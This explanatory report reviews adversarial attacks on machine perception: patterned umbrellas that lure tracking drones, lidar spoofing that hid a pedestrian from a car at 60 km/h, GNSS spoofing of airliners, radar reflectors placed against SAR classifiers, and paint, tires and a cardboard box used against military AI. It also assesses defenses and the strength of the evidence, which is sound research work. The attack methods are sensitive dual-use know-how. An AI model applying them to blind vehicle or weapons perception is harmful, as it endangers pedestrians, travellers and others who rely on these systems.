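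The researchers also report success rates of up to 100% against four trackers to which they had full access. In those tests, an experimenter carried a drone along the ground toward the umbrella until the box was back to its original size. The trials started 6 to 12 meters away, so several began inside the 9-meter capture range. The flights with commercial drones are better evidence, despite their lower success rates.

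### Why the cars resisted and the drones did not

Both teams attacked unknown models in finished products, but they needed to cause different errors. The altered signs had to stop the car from detecting anything, while the umbrella only had to make the tracker draw its box in the wrong place. The drone also kept adjusting its position to follow the latest box, so each error brought it closer to the umbrella. The cars' memory made the attack harder, because one correct detection could cancel many later errors.

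The short distance also helped the umbrella. The drones started at most 12 meters away, and the umbrella covered much of the person. The cars, by contrast, began their approach about 50 meters from the signs.

The studies also counted differently. The 6.7% for cars is an average over every pattern, including the ones that never worked, while the drone figures cover only the best umbrella. Reporting only the best sign pattern against the most vulnerable car would give 100%, and averaging over all the umbrellas would give much less than 60% or 80%.

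Neither result applies directly to a military drone. DJI told the news site Military.com, for the 2026 report *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method*, that its products "are not intended for military purposes". An attack drone is supposed to reach its target, so drawing it closer doesn't protect the target. A defending army would have to shift the box sideways, as Jia and colleagues did in image files, and shift it far enough to make the drone miss.

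### Several sensors

A printed patch that fools a camera has no effect on radar, so a second kind of sensor can detect what the first one missed. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining their readings. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a camera, a thermal camera and a radar each detect a real vehicle 90% of the time, each raise a false alarm in 5% of empty scenes, and make their errors independently.

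| Rule for raising an alert | Finds a real vehicle | Finds it when a patch blinds the camera | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | 99.9% | 99% | 14% |
| Two of the three | 97% | 81% | 0.7% |
| All three | 73% | 0% | 0.01% |

A system that reports a target only when all three sensors detect it is easier to hide from than the camera alone, because the attacker can choose which sensor to fool. Reporting a target when any one sensor detects it makes hiding hard, but it also makes the system easy to flood with decoys.

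However, the sensors' errors may not be independent. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an accident in March 2018, when an Uber test car with lidar, radar and cameras killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody had attacked the car. According to the RAND team's reading of the official accident report, the camera did not detect her until two seconds before the impact. The software changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds, and each time it discarded its record of where she had been. When it labeled her "other", it assumed she was standing still, so it never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path.

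Zhang and colleagues infer that the software accepted each sensor's detections as they appeared and did not fuse the data. Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify the woman correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. An object unlike the training data for one sensor's model may also be unlike the training data for the others. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a system keep one internal record of the objects around it and match every new detection to that record, whatever the label. Uber made a similar change, and the investigators reported that the updated software would have prevented the collision. The accident also suggests that an attacker could have erased a vehicle's track in the original software without hiding the vehicle, by using a pattern that made its label keep changing.

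Some adversarial attacks now work on more than one kind of sensor, although Zhang and colleagues say they are currently limited to one. The clothing described earlier evaded detectors that combine color and thermal images. An attacker can target a camera and lidar together by changing an object's shape, which alters both the picture and the laser returns. Xie and colleagues cite a 2021 study of this combination, *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR*. An attacker can also spoof a sensor with false laser or radio signals. Still, the attacker must control another physical effect for each added sensor. For example, a pattern that works on color and thermal cameras does not affect radar.

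### Human review

In RAND's scenario, people check only what the AI flags. This is a good safeguard against decoys, because an analyst can usually see that a patch of colored squares is not a tank. It offers almost no protection against hiding, because nobody looks for a vehicle that the AI did not flag. The same limit applies where a person must approve each strike, as in much of Ukraine's use of drones, because approval begins only after the system has found a target.

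An army can also have people check a random sample of the unflagged footage. If a hidden vehicle appears in 20 unflagged clips and analysts watch 1% of all such clips, they have an 18% chance of watching at least one of those 20. They might notice the vehicle easily, because a pattern that hides it from a detector is often conspicuous to a person.

Human operators help more when they are already watching. If an attack only makes a drone lose its target, the operator can select the target again, which is why Xie and colleagues chose to draw drones closer. They asked 200 people in the US about the umbrellas, and only 5.9% found the FlyTrap pattern suspicious. But a soldier looking for an enemy would probably be more alert than these members of the public.

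### Defenses against attackers who adapt

A defender can check the boxes for anomalies. PercepGuard, for example, predicts an object's class from how its box has moved and changed over the last ten frames. It raises an alarm if a tracked pedestrian's box does not behave like a pedestrian's. Xie and colleagues tested PercepGuard on recorded video, with full access to the trackers. It caught 61% of the ordinary umbrella attacks, but only 3% when they optimized the attacks to evade it too.

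Another check, VOGUES, compares the tracker's box with one from a separate detector and examines the person's pose. It caught 89% of ordinary attacks and 52% of attacks adapted to evade it. But it also raised an alarm for 66% of harmless umbrellas, so a user would soon learn to ignore it. Adapting to either check reduced the attack's effectiveness by at most about 10 percentage points, and sometimes not at all.

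Other defenses try to remove the patch before the detector sees it. Pathak, Shrestha and AlMahmoud (2024), in *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection*, trained a small network to repaint covered parts of vehicles in drone images. They trained it on ordinary textures instead of adversarial patches, so it does not depend on one style of attack. Without this defense, adversarial patches covering 20% of each vehicle's bounding box hid an average of 84% of the vehicles that seven detectors would otherwise have found. Plain gray patches of the same size hid 53%. The repainting cut the attack success rate by about 30% and added about 4% to the processing time.

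That is a small burden for a small drone, but more than half of the attacked vehicles would still have gone undetected, whether the 30% is relative or in percentage points. The researchers also left out vehicles that filled less than 0.1% of the picture, including many distant ones. An attacker who knew about the repainting network could compute the gradient through both it and the detector. Xie and colleagues note that defenses that transform the input fail against attacks that average strongly over many transformations.

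Adversarial training changes the model itself. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway:

minimize over w: E [ max over δ: L(w, x + δ) ]

The inner step looks for the alteration δ, within chosen limits, that most increases the loss L on image x. The outer step adjusts the weights w to lower that loss, averaged over the training images. This training can make attacks much less effective. But the developer has to compute an attack at every training step, and Pathak and colleagues note that the model often becomes less accurate on ordinary images. The training also covers only alterations within the chosen limits, so an attacker can look for one outside them. Xie and colleagues knew of no adversarial training designed for trackers that follow a single object.

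Retraining after an attack is simpler. Zhang and colleagues argue that an adversarial attack works only once if the defender discovers it, because developers can easily train the model on that specific example. The RAND team's radar detector recovered almost completely after training on images with metal reflectors. But the reflector looked much the same every time, and the team did not report attacking the retrained detector with a new design. An enemy who obtains the updated model can compute another pattern against it.

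The outcome then depends on who reacts faster. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a defender needs days to weeks to develop a countermeasure and hours to install the new software. The attacker would have to repaint its vehicles, which is slower. However, the defender cannot start until someone notices the attack, and a successful hiding attack produces no alert of its own. The researchers say noticing it could take any length of time, depending on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts.

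## Does deceiving the sensor transfer better than deceiving the model?

A camera accurately records an adversarial patch, such as colored squares on a roof, and the error arises when the detector interprets the image. Sensor spoofing corrupts the measurement itself. For example, a receiver that decodes counterfeit navigation signals reports a false position, which misleads every program or person relying on it.

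A sensor turns the state of the world, s, into a reading z = h(s), and a model turns that reading into an answer, f(z). Deceiving the model exploits a weakness in f, so another model or a person looking at the same z may well answer correctly. Deceiving the sensor produces a z that would be right for some other scene, so even a perfect f would give the wrong answer. An attacker can deceive the sensor without a copy of the enemy model's weights, but needs to know how the sensor works.

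### Counterfeit satellite signals

A navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. The receiver multiplies each signal's travel time by the speed of light, c, to get an apparent distance ρᵢ to satellite i, and then solves a set of equations:

ρᵢ = |x − pᵢ| + c · b

Here pᵢ is the satellite's position, x is the receiver's position and b is the error in the receiver's clock, expressed as a time. The three coordinates of x and the clock error make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

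A jammer drowns out the satellite signals with noise, so the receiver can no longer calculate its position. A spoofer broadcasts imitations with altered timing. Shifting every signal by the same amount would change only b, the receiver's clock error, so the spoofer must shift them by different amounts to move the position. A shift of one microsecond changes the apparent distance to a satellite by 300 meters. The receiver then solves its equations correctly but gets the wrong position, and no trained model is involved in the calculation.

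The main civilian satellite navigation signals have public formats, and civilian receivers all solve much the same equations, so a spoofer that works on one receiver has a good chance of working on many. Someone attacking image detectors would have a similar advantage only if every army used the same published weights.

The best records of interference come from airliners. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), by the airlines' trade association IATA, uses automatically recorded aircraft data to count how often aircraft lost their GPS signal. The rate rose from 30.9 losses per 1,000 flights in 2022 to 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. The worst areas include those around conflict zones, the Black Sea, the eastern Mediterranean and the Middle East. IATA calls military forces the most significant source of deliberate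 interference with civil aviation. These figures measure lost signals and are a poor guide to spoofing, because a spoofed receiver may still report a position.

Counts of spoofing vary widely. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, counted about 6,000 incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach to landing, according to RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), a summary of a trade-press article. The summary also quotes an estimate that real occurrences are 50 times more frequent than reported ones, which would mean about 820 a day. *GNSS Interference*, from the training company FlightSafety, cites a US government average of 900 reports a day worldwide in June 2025. The similarity between these daily totals could be chance, because one estimates occurrences while the other counts reports, and they may cover different areas. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported more than 700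 flights with suspected spoofing in Gulf air corridors by March 2026.

Outside observers have to infer much of this from what the aircraft broadcast. EASA looks for aircraft that had a good signal and then began to broadcast a poor integrity value, a measure of how far others can trust the reported position. It treats a jump between positions that would require an impossible speed as a possible sign of spoofing.

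The effects of spoofing can outlast the false signal. A presentation at a September 2026 workshop of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, covered 397 transatlantic flights affected by spoofing over the Black Sea (ICAO, 2026). About 74% broadcast a good integrity value again after leaving the area. About 10% were still broadcasting the lowest value when they reached oceanic airspace, on the far side of Europe.

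This is the clearest case of an attack transferring to the field. The receivers were finished products in normal service, and the spoofers did not control the aircraft's route or equipment. But it is not an attack on machine learning, and most of the airliners were probably not the intended targets. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* describes signals meant for military aircraft and drones affecting commercial aircraft. The airline figures don't measure how often those signals misdirected a weapon, and military equipment may have encrypted signals and antennas that reject interference.

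### Injecting lidar points

Lidar measures the time t between firing a laser pulse and receiving its echo. The object's distance is d = c · t / 2, where c is the speed of light, so an echo after 100 nanoseconds puts a point 15 meters away. Repeating this in many directions gives a point cloud, which is a three-dimensional map of these points. A spoofer shines its own laser into the sensor to add false points or to hide an object by overwriting its echoes.

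A spoofer that waits for a lidar pulse and sends it back can create false points only at its own distance or beyond. From 10 meters away, its reply arrives at least 67 nanoseconds after the lidar fired, so the false point appears at 10 meters or more. To place a false object closer, the spoofer has to predict the next pulse. This was easy with the Velodyne VLP-16, the lidar in most early studies, because it fired its 16 lasers in a fixed sequence every 55 microseconds.

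Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tried to create a false obstacle about 5 meters ahead of a car running Apollo, Baidu's driving software. They first injected points in simple shapes such as a wall. Apollo's learned detector never detected an obstacle, possibly because the laser covered only 8 degrees of the view. They then used full access to the detector to choose where to place the points. Ordinary optimization succeeded 30% of the time on average, and a broader search raised this to about 75%. They measured what their laser could do to a real VLP-16 lidar, modeled those effects at the detector's input, and used a simulator to test how the car would respond.

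That attack had to deceive both the sensor and the model. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues improved the spoofer's optics and electronics and injected more than 6,000 points, enough to form the shape of a car or a person. Earlier work had injected about 200. They found that an attacker with this equipment did not need to exploit any weakness in the detector to make it report an object just ahead.

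But the stronger attack, injecting a chosen pattern, transferred poorly between sensors. It was feasible on only one of the nine lidars that Sato and colleagues studied, the VLP-16. Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses at random. Some also use a fingerprint, thought to be a varying interval between two pulses that an echo has to reproduce. Manufacturers introduced these features to stop nearby lidars from interfering with one another, but the features also prevent a spoofer from predicting the next pulse. A spoofer who can't predict the timing has a similar problem to a patch designer who lacks the model's weights.

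Removing objects requires less knowledge because the spoofer doesn't have to follow the lidar's pulse schedule. In the high-frequency attack that Sato and colleagues introduced, the spoofer fires pulses much faster than the lidar does, so the lidar records random distances in place of the real ones. The attack could remove more than 5,000 points from an area 10 meters square, enough to hide five cars. However, the tests used a stationary lidar at a range of no more than 10 meters.

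### From the laboratory to a car at 60 km/h

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested removal attacks on a moving car. They surveyed earlier physical tests and found that none had exceeded a range of 15 meters or a speed of 5 km/h. The lidar is a small target, so it is hard to keep the laser on it from farther away. An ordinary camera could not find the lidar from 10 meters, so the team used an infrared camera, which could detect the lidar's laser light from 100 meters, and a motor that kept the spoofer pointed at the lidar.

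A pedestrian stood beside a closed test road, 10 meters from the spoofer. A driver approached at up to 60 km/h in a car with a lidar on its roof, and the attack began when the car was about 110 meters from the spoofer. The researchers made four runs at each speed. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian. The attack figures come from the runs at 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attack | Hesai AT128, no attack | Hesai AT128, attack |
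|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

Against the Livox Horizon, one of the newer lidars, the high-frequency attack hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was 20 meters away. The researchers give that as the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. A car at that speed takes 3 seconds to go from 70 meters away to 20, so the pedestrian was missing from nearly every scan for about that long. Higher speed did not weaken the attack.

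The Hesai AT128 fingerprints its laser pulses, which largely defeats the ordinary high-frequency attack. From 2 meters away, that attack removed at most about 20% of the points before the spoofer's laser overheated. The team therefore wrote a version that rests the laser while the lidar scans elsewhere and fires faster while the lidar scans the target. This version removed nearly all the points from 2 meters. On the road, it worked well at distances over 30 meters. At 20 to 30 meters it succeeded 50% of the time, but the detector missed the pedestrian just as often without an attack, so that rate doesn't show that the attack had any effect. The researchers attribute the decline at close range mainly to scans in which the spoofer failed to pick up the lidar's pulses, which it needs for timing.

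The team also attacked a small autonomous vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving program. The vehicle normally stopped 7 meters before an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the car. In another run, the team injected points that formed a wall, and the vehicle stopped for as long as the attack lasted. The crash happened at only 5 km/h, and the lidar was an older model. But the program found objects by grouping neighboring points rather than using a learned detector, so the test shows that the attack works when there is no neural network to fool.

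Software that uses lidar to locate a vehicle is also vulnerable. It matches each scan to a map or to earlier scans, so false points can shift the match. In real tests on ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) caused position errors of more than 4.2 meters, greater than the width of a typical traffic lane, in three popular localization algorithms. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues report that earlier attacks often failed in cities and indoors, where scans contain many distinctive shapes, and that moving the injected points in a coordinated way raised the success rate there.

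An attacker may not need a laser to deceive lidar. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors to add objects to lidar data or remove them. A mirror redirects the lidar's pulse, but the lidar places the echo along the original line of sight. The researchers confirmed the optical effect in controlled physical experiments and used a simulator to test many configurations of the attack.

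An army would find a laser spoofer harder to use than it was in these tests, where the road was flat and straight, the team knew the lidar's height, and the spoofer could aim only from side to side. Someone would also have to put the device within sight of the approaching vehicle, where an infrared camera might detect its laser.

A vehicle can probably detect the high-frequency attack, because the random points form a distinctive pattern. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues suggest that it should then slow down, but in a war the enemy may want a vehicle to stop whenever it detects jamming. Recovering the hidden scene is much harder than detecting the attack. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) argues that the corrupted point cloud contains almost no usable information about the scene, and proposes using the full waveform of the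 returning light instead.

### Reflectors and radar images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images through cloud and at night. An ordinary radar beam spreads to a width of about λR/D, where λ is the wavelength, R the distance and D the length of the antenna. With a wavelength of 3 centimeters and a 3-meter antenna, the beam is 5 kilometers wide at a distance of 500 kilometers, far too wide to show a vehicle. An aircraft or satellite using SAR instead sends pulses from successive positions along its path, and a computer combines the echoes as if they came from one very long antenna. In the standard mode, the finest detail along the path is about D/2 at any distance, or 1.5 meters in this example.

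A corner reflector is three metal plates set at right angles, which bounce a radar pulse back toward its source. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reflector one foot wide can have a radar cross section of 500 square meters, so it appears as a very bright spot in the image. Distance is therefore less of a problem for a reflector than for a printed patch.

Reflectors also resemble patches in that the radar correctly records a bright object that is really there. The RAND team simulated a reflector on each vehicle, a crude alteration that cut the detector's mAP from 57% to 32% until the team retrained it. When the team scattered reflectors at random through the scene, mAP stayed at 57%, so the reflectors did harm only on or near a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues consider reflectors a poor way to hide anything, because a simple program can find bright spots and the enemy may then send a camera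 to look.

In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) computed where to place radar reflectors to fool a model. They simulated the reflectors on and around vehicles in MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of military vehicles. Their main target was AConvNet, a classifier that correctly labeled 99.6% of the unaltered test images. They defined the fooling rate as the share of correctly labeled images that the model got wrong after they added the reflectors, averaged over the vehicle classes.

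| Simulated attack on AConvNet | Average fooling rate |
|---|---|
| One reflector, exact radar direction known | 99.2% |
| One reflector, direction known to within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| Three reflectors, direction unknown | 40.7% |
| Four reflectors, direction unknown | 69.1% |
| Eight reflectors, direction unknown | 82.2% |
| Four reflectors with random settings, direction unknown | 7.4% |

Earlier studies assumed that the attacker knew the radar's exact direction. This simulation produced a rate of 99.2% under the same assumption. That figure could badly mislead a planner who does not know where a satellite or aircraft will pass.

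The gap between 69.1% and 7.4% is good evidence that the computed layout exploited the model, since both sets of four reflectors covered all horizontal directions. But the random layouts may have placed some reflectors well away from the vehicle. RAND put reflectors on vehicles without computing their positions, and these did much more harm than its scattered ones. A fairer control would therefore place reflectors on the vehicle without using the model to choose their positions.

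Some layouts also transferred between models. Those computed on AConvNet had a higher fooling rate against AlexNet (76.9%) than against AConvNet itself, but layouts computed on other models often lost much of their effect when used against a different one. The classifiers were trained without reflectors, so retraining might undo the attack, as it did in RAND's test.

Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on a SAR system. Their simulation ignores radar shadows and the echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors. An army would have to know the radar's specifications and position each reflector precisely, possibly where it would block a turret or a sight. If the vehicle moved, the crew might have to realign all the reflectors. The results are level 1 evidence, even though researchers commonly call these attacks "physical".

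An emitter can deceive the radar itself by recording the radar's pulses and transmitting altered copies, which can add noise or false objects anywhere in the image. Zhang and colleagues at RAND argue that this could fool "both AI and humans", so an enemy with such equipment would have no reason to use noise that fools only AI. But the emitter has to track the radar very accurately, and the RAND team did not test how well it would work.

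### What carries over to patches

Satellite-navigation spoofing shows that false inputs can mislead automated systems over large areas during a war. It can't be used to estimate how often adversarial patches would work, because a counterfeit radio signal avoids the main obstacles to a patch, which are the unknown model, the viewing angle and the number of pixels. Counting spoofed aircraft as successful adversarial attacks on AI would therefore make the case for patches look much stronger than it is.

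The two kinds of attack also need different defenses. Todd Humphreys, quoted in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), expects retraining to defeat any particular paint scheme on Russian vehicles, because the picture still shows the vehicle and a better model can learn to recognize it. But retraining cannot recover a position from signals that no longer contain it, so the system needs either an independent measurement or a way to authenticate the signal. For example, Nagata and colleagues detected false lidar points by comparing the calculated position with readings from motion sensors, which a laser cannot reach.

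RAND's argument about emitters suggests that an enemy able to deceive the sensor would not bother with adversarial examples, and the history of lidar injection supports this. Cao and colleagues had to exploit the detector because their laser could inject so few points, but better equipment later removed that need. An army hiding a truck from a camera, however, usually controls only the truck's surface. Paint also costs little, emits nothing and does not have to track the drone. Adversarial patches could therefore be useful where an army cannot deceive the sensor directly, provided they work at the drone's distance and angle.

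## What have armed forces done to fool AI in practice?

Soldiers have tried to hide from machine vision with paint, tires and a cardboard box. No public account of these cases describes a computed pattern, so they all count as crude alterations. The accounts give a good idea of what troops try when they expect to face AI, but contain few measurements of whether these methods work.

### Striped trucks in Ukraine

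In late May 2026, photographs of a Russian KamAZ truck with black and white stripes appeared on Telegram. UNIAN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати техніку "під зебру"* credits one of them to a Ukrainian channel, Exilenova+. On June 1, Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, described two makes of truck, KamAZ and Ural, and at least two patterns, one with roughly straight zebra stripes and another with swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both patterns cover most of the truck's outside, including the wheels and tires.

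The coverage includes no count of striped trucks and no Russian explanation for the paint, so observers infer its purpose from the timing. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, the pictures appeared as Ukraine stepped up drone attacks on trucks and other supply targets up to 200 kilometers behind the front.

One of the drones in this campaign is the Hornet, a US-made polystyrene aircraft that reportedly costs $6,000. Lrytas' *Kariniai sunkvežimiai virsta „zebrais“* (2026), which relays reporting by The Telegraph, describes its targeting as semi-autonomous and trained on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment. RFE/RL describes a "choose-and-forget" attack, in which AI may flag objects in the drone's video, the operator selects one, and the drone dives at it without further steering. One operator could therefore oversee several drones at once.

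Some experts think the Hornet can also find and strike targets by itself. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian initiative that develops military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorizes strikes, although AI may help with parts of the process.

If the spokesman is right, the paint can help mainly while the AI is searching, as Newdick also suggests. How much it helps then depends on how closely the operator watches the video. Suppose the AI flags 90% of plain trucks and 50% of striped ones. Suppose an operator with one drone notices 80% of the trucks the AI misses, while an operator with five notices 20%.

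| Drones per operator | Plain trucks found | Striped trucks found |
|---|---|---|
| One | 98% | 90% |
| Five | 92% | 60% |

With these invented numbers, the paint helps little against an attentive operator and much more against one who relies on the AI's flags. Once the operator has selected a truck, the paint may make no difference, because a tracker can follow an object without identifying it.

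### Why uncomputed paint might confuse a model

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns to associate colors, patterns and textures with each label. For Russian vehicles, these would include forest green paint and the "Z" symbol of the invasion. He expects stripes that were not in the training data to affect the detector's performance. Developers could make the detector more tolerant of unusual paint, but De Cubber warns that a model trained on military buses should not generalize to school buses. Ukraine's drones look for targets on roads that civilian vehicles also use, so their detectors have to be fairly narrow, which makes them easier to confuse.

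Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin makes a similar argument. He told RFE/RL that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution" and may be more effective than many people realize. He adds in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) that an AI may not recognize a striped truck because such trucks are unlikely to appear in its training data. Neither expert reports a test on a striped truck.

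The linear classifier from the first section roughly shows why paint can matter even if nobody computed the pattern. In an image of 10,000 pixels with weights of size 0.02, random speckle of strength 0.02 shifted the score by about 0.04. Paint can change a pixel by 0.5, 25 times as much, so random changes of that size would shift the score by about 1. Stripes also change whole blocks of pixels together. If the image consists of 100 blocks and the weights within each block are equal, the typical shift is about 10, far larger than the score of 2 that corresponded to 88% confidence in "tank".

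But in this simple model, the paint raises the score as often as it lowers it. A real detector probably loses confidence more often than it gains it when a vehicle looks unfamiliar, though the painter cannot know by how much. An attacker who computes the pattern chooses which way the score moves, and so depends much less on luck.

### Thermal cameras and human operators

Ukrainian critics doubt that the stripes are useful. The military analysis site Defense Express compares them with dazzle camouflage, the geometric patterns navies painted on ships in the First World War. These made it harder for an enemy using an optical instrument to judge a ship's speed, course and distance. Khomenko reports in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* that Defense Express objects that machine vision does not work like an optical rangefinder. This is true, but De Cubber and Humphreys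 expect the paint to work for a different reason.

The objection about thermal cameras is more serious. Defense Express argues that paint patterns do not affect thermal cameras, which are increasingly common on drones, and that an operator using one might not notice the stripes. This is probably right at night, because ordinary black and white paints have similar emissivity. In sunshine, the dark stripes absorb more light and get warmer. If they were 5°C warmer than the white ones, they would emit about 7% more radiation, and a faint pattern could appear. The engine and exhaust would still be visible as hot areas.

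Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Army TV that the paint would not stop his forces from destroying the trucks and that his drones will hit "zebras, ostriches or rhinos", according to ta3's *„Zebry“ na fronte* (2026). ta3 quotes no data from him. He and Humphreys could both be right, because Kolesnyk is talking about hitting a truck and Humphreys about whether AI recognizes it. Humphreys agrees that a person can easily see through the disguise.

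The paint could even make trucks easier to find. Newdick notes that people can spot striped trucks far more easily than plain ones, so the paint makes sense only where no Ukrainian is likely to be watching, either in person or through a camera. Developers could also train drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield has them.

### Did the paint work?

News searches found no footage of a strike on a striped truck and no separate loss figures for striped and plain trucks. Such records may exist on Telegram or in military files. Published videos would be one-sided anyway, because units post their successful strikes and have no strike to show when a drone flies past a truck without flagging it.

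The closest documented case involves a truck carrying rockets for an Uragan launcher. According to Censor.net's *Дронарі SIGNUM уразили замасковану російську вантажівку з боєприпасами для РСЗВ "Ураган"*, Russian troops had repainted it in bright civilian colors to disguise it from drones with AI guidance. Operators from Ukraine's SIGNUM battalion spotted the truck despite the paint and destroyed it with an attack drone. The account relies on the battalion's own footage and includes no information about how any AI classified the truck.

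Counting destroyed trucks would not quickly show whether the paint works either. Lrytas reports that Tochnyi, an open-source monitoring group, identified 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, but that count does not distinguish between paint schemes, and the first photographs of striped trucks appeared only at the end of the month. Suppose that in a later month with 130 strikes, 5% of the trucks on the road had stripes. If the paint had no effect, about 6 or 7 of the strikes would hit striped trucks. If it halved the risk, about 3 or 4 would. But even with useless paint, there would be an 11% chance of 3 or fewer hits, so one month's count could not reliably reveal even an effect that large.

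Both sides may already be adapting. Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that Russia keeps trying new camouflage and that Ukraine keeps adjusting in response, but declined to give details. Humphreys expects that developers would need thousands of images of striped vehicles to retrain a classifier, and the Russians could then change the pattern. RFE/RL suggests that the swirling design may be such a change. The timing makes that doubtful, because Defense Express reported the first striped truck on May 30 and Newdick described both patterns two days later. Different crews may instead have painted their trucks differently.

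### Tires on Russian bombers

In about August 2023, Russian air bases began using another crude method, laying old tires on bombers and strike aircraft. A satellite image from August 28 shows a Tu-95MS bomber at Engels-2 Air Base with tires on its wings and the top of its fuselage. The publication TWZ suggested that the tires were probably there to confuse missiles and drones that find their target by image matching.

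An image-matching seeker compares what its camera records with a stored picture of the target. A common measure of the match is the correlation between the two:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)² )

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the brightness of pixel i in the stored picture and the camera image, and ā and b̄ are the averages. A perfect match gives a correlation of 1. Suppose a row of five stored pixels shows a pale wing against dark concrete, with brightness (0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2). If tires darken two of the wing pixels to 0.1, the camera records (0.2, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2), and the correlation falls to 0.25. Real tires cover a smaller share of an aircraft than this, so the correlation would usually fall less. Tires could therefore disrupt a seeker that has no trained model.

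Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited the tires as an example in September 2024 while discussing AI models and data. She said that with tires on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Newdick treats this as confirmation that the tires were meant to fool image-matching seekers. Moore's comment is good evidence that a senior US official took the method seriously, but in the remarks that Newdick and RFE/RL quote, she does not name a model, describe a test or mention a missile that missed.

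According to Newdick's summary, Moore was also concerned that programmers could spend a great deal of time teaching a model to cope with one alteration and gain very little once a new one appeared.

Russia has used crude decoys too. RFE/RL reports that Russian forces painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at their bases to lure missiles onto empty concrete. A flat outline might fool a seeker that uses only a camera image, but a sensor that measures height could distinguish it from a real aircraft.

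### Marines in a cardboard box

The best-known American case is a test of a system that DARPA's Squad X program was developing to detect people approaching a squad. Phil Root, deputy director of an office at DARPA, described the test and its result to Paul Scharre for the book *Four Battlegrounds*. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* gives the details. For six days, Marines walked around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh, they tried to reach and touch the robot without being detected.

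Eight Marines tried to evade the system, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 meters. Two hid under a cardboard box, and Root recalled that they giggled audibly the whole way. Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him. WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) repeats the account but gives the distance as 300 yards. It is also a summary of Scharre's book, so it doesn't independently confirm the account.

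The Marines' success is a clear example of out-of-distribution failure, because the system had learned from people walking and the Marines no longer looked like that. They didn't need access to the model's weights, but they knew what was in its training data because they had supplied it. An enemy would not normally have this knowledge.

Eight attempts are also too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. If each Marine had a 31% chance of being detected, there would be a 5% chance that all eight got through. The true rate could be even higher, because at least four of them worked in pairs, so their attempts were not independent. The published accounts also lack a control, such as how often the system detected Marines who walked up normally on the seventh day.

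The exercise is also limited evidence about vehicles and current systems. Root noted that people are harder for a detector to learn than tanks because a person looks different when walking, standing or carrying a weapon. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result does not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and detectors have improved since then. He still expects the general problem to persist because military AI faces opponents who keep changing their behavior.

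The table compares these cases using the report's six levels of evidence. Each case's level is based on where the method was used, even if the evidence that it worked comes from a much less realistic setting.

| Crude alteration | Level of evidence | Recorded effect on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes on trucks | 6 (combat) | None found |
| Civilian colors on a truck | 6 (combat) | Unknown; operators found and destroyed the truck |
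| Tires on aircraft | 6 (combat) | Moore's general remark, without test figures |
| Box, somersaults and fir tree | 5 (exercise), against a prototype | None of eight Marines detected |

None of the alterations looks computer-optimized, but appearance cannot prove that someone made a pattern by hand, because the stickers that Eykholt and colleagues computed for stop signs were also black and white. A computed pattern would probably look nearly identical on every truck, since copying errors could weaken its effect. The patterns on the Russian trucks vary, which fits hand painting better.

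### RAND's comparison of crude and computed attacks

If a Marine can evade a detector with a cardboard box, an army needs a good reason to compute a patch, and many academic studies don't provide one. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2018 review in which Gilmer and colleagues concluded that many threat models in this field are unrealistic or contrived. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For example, a study may allow only changes too faint for a person to notice, but a soldier hiding from a drone doesn't face that limit if nobody is watching the video. Zhang and colleagues add that researchers often develop new attacks without considering whether anyone could use them.

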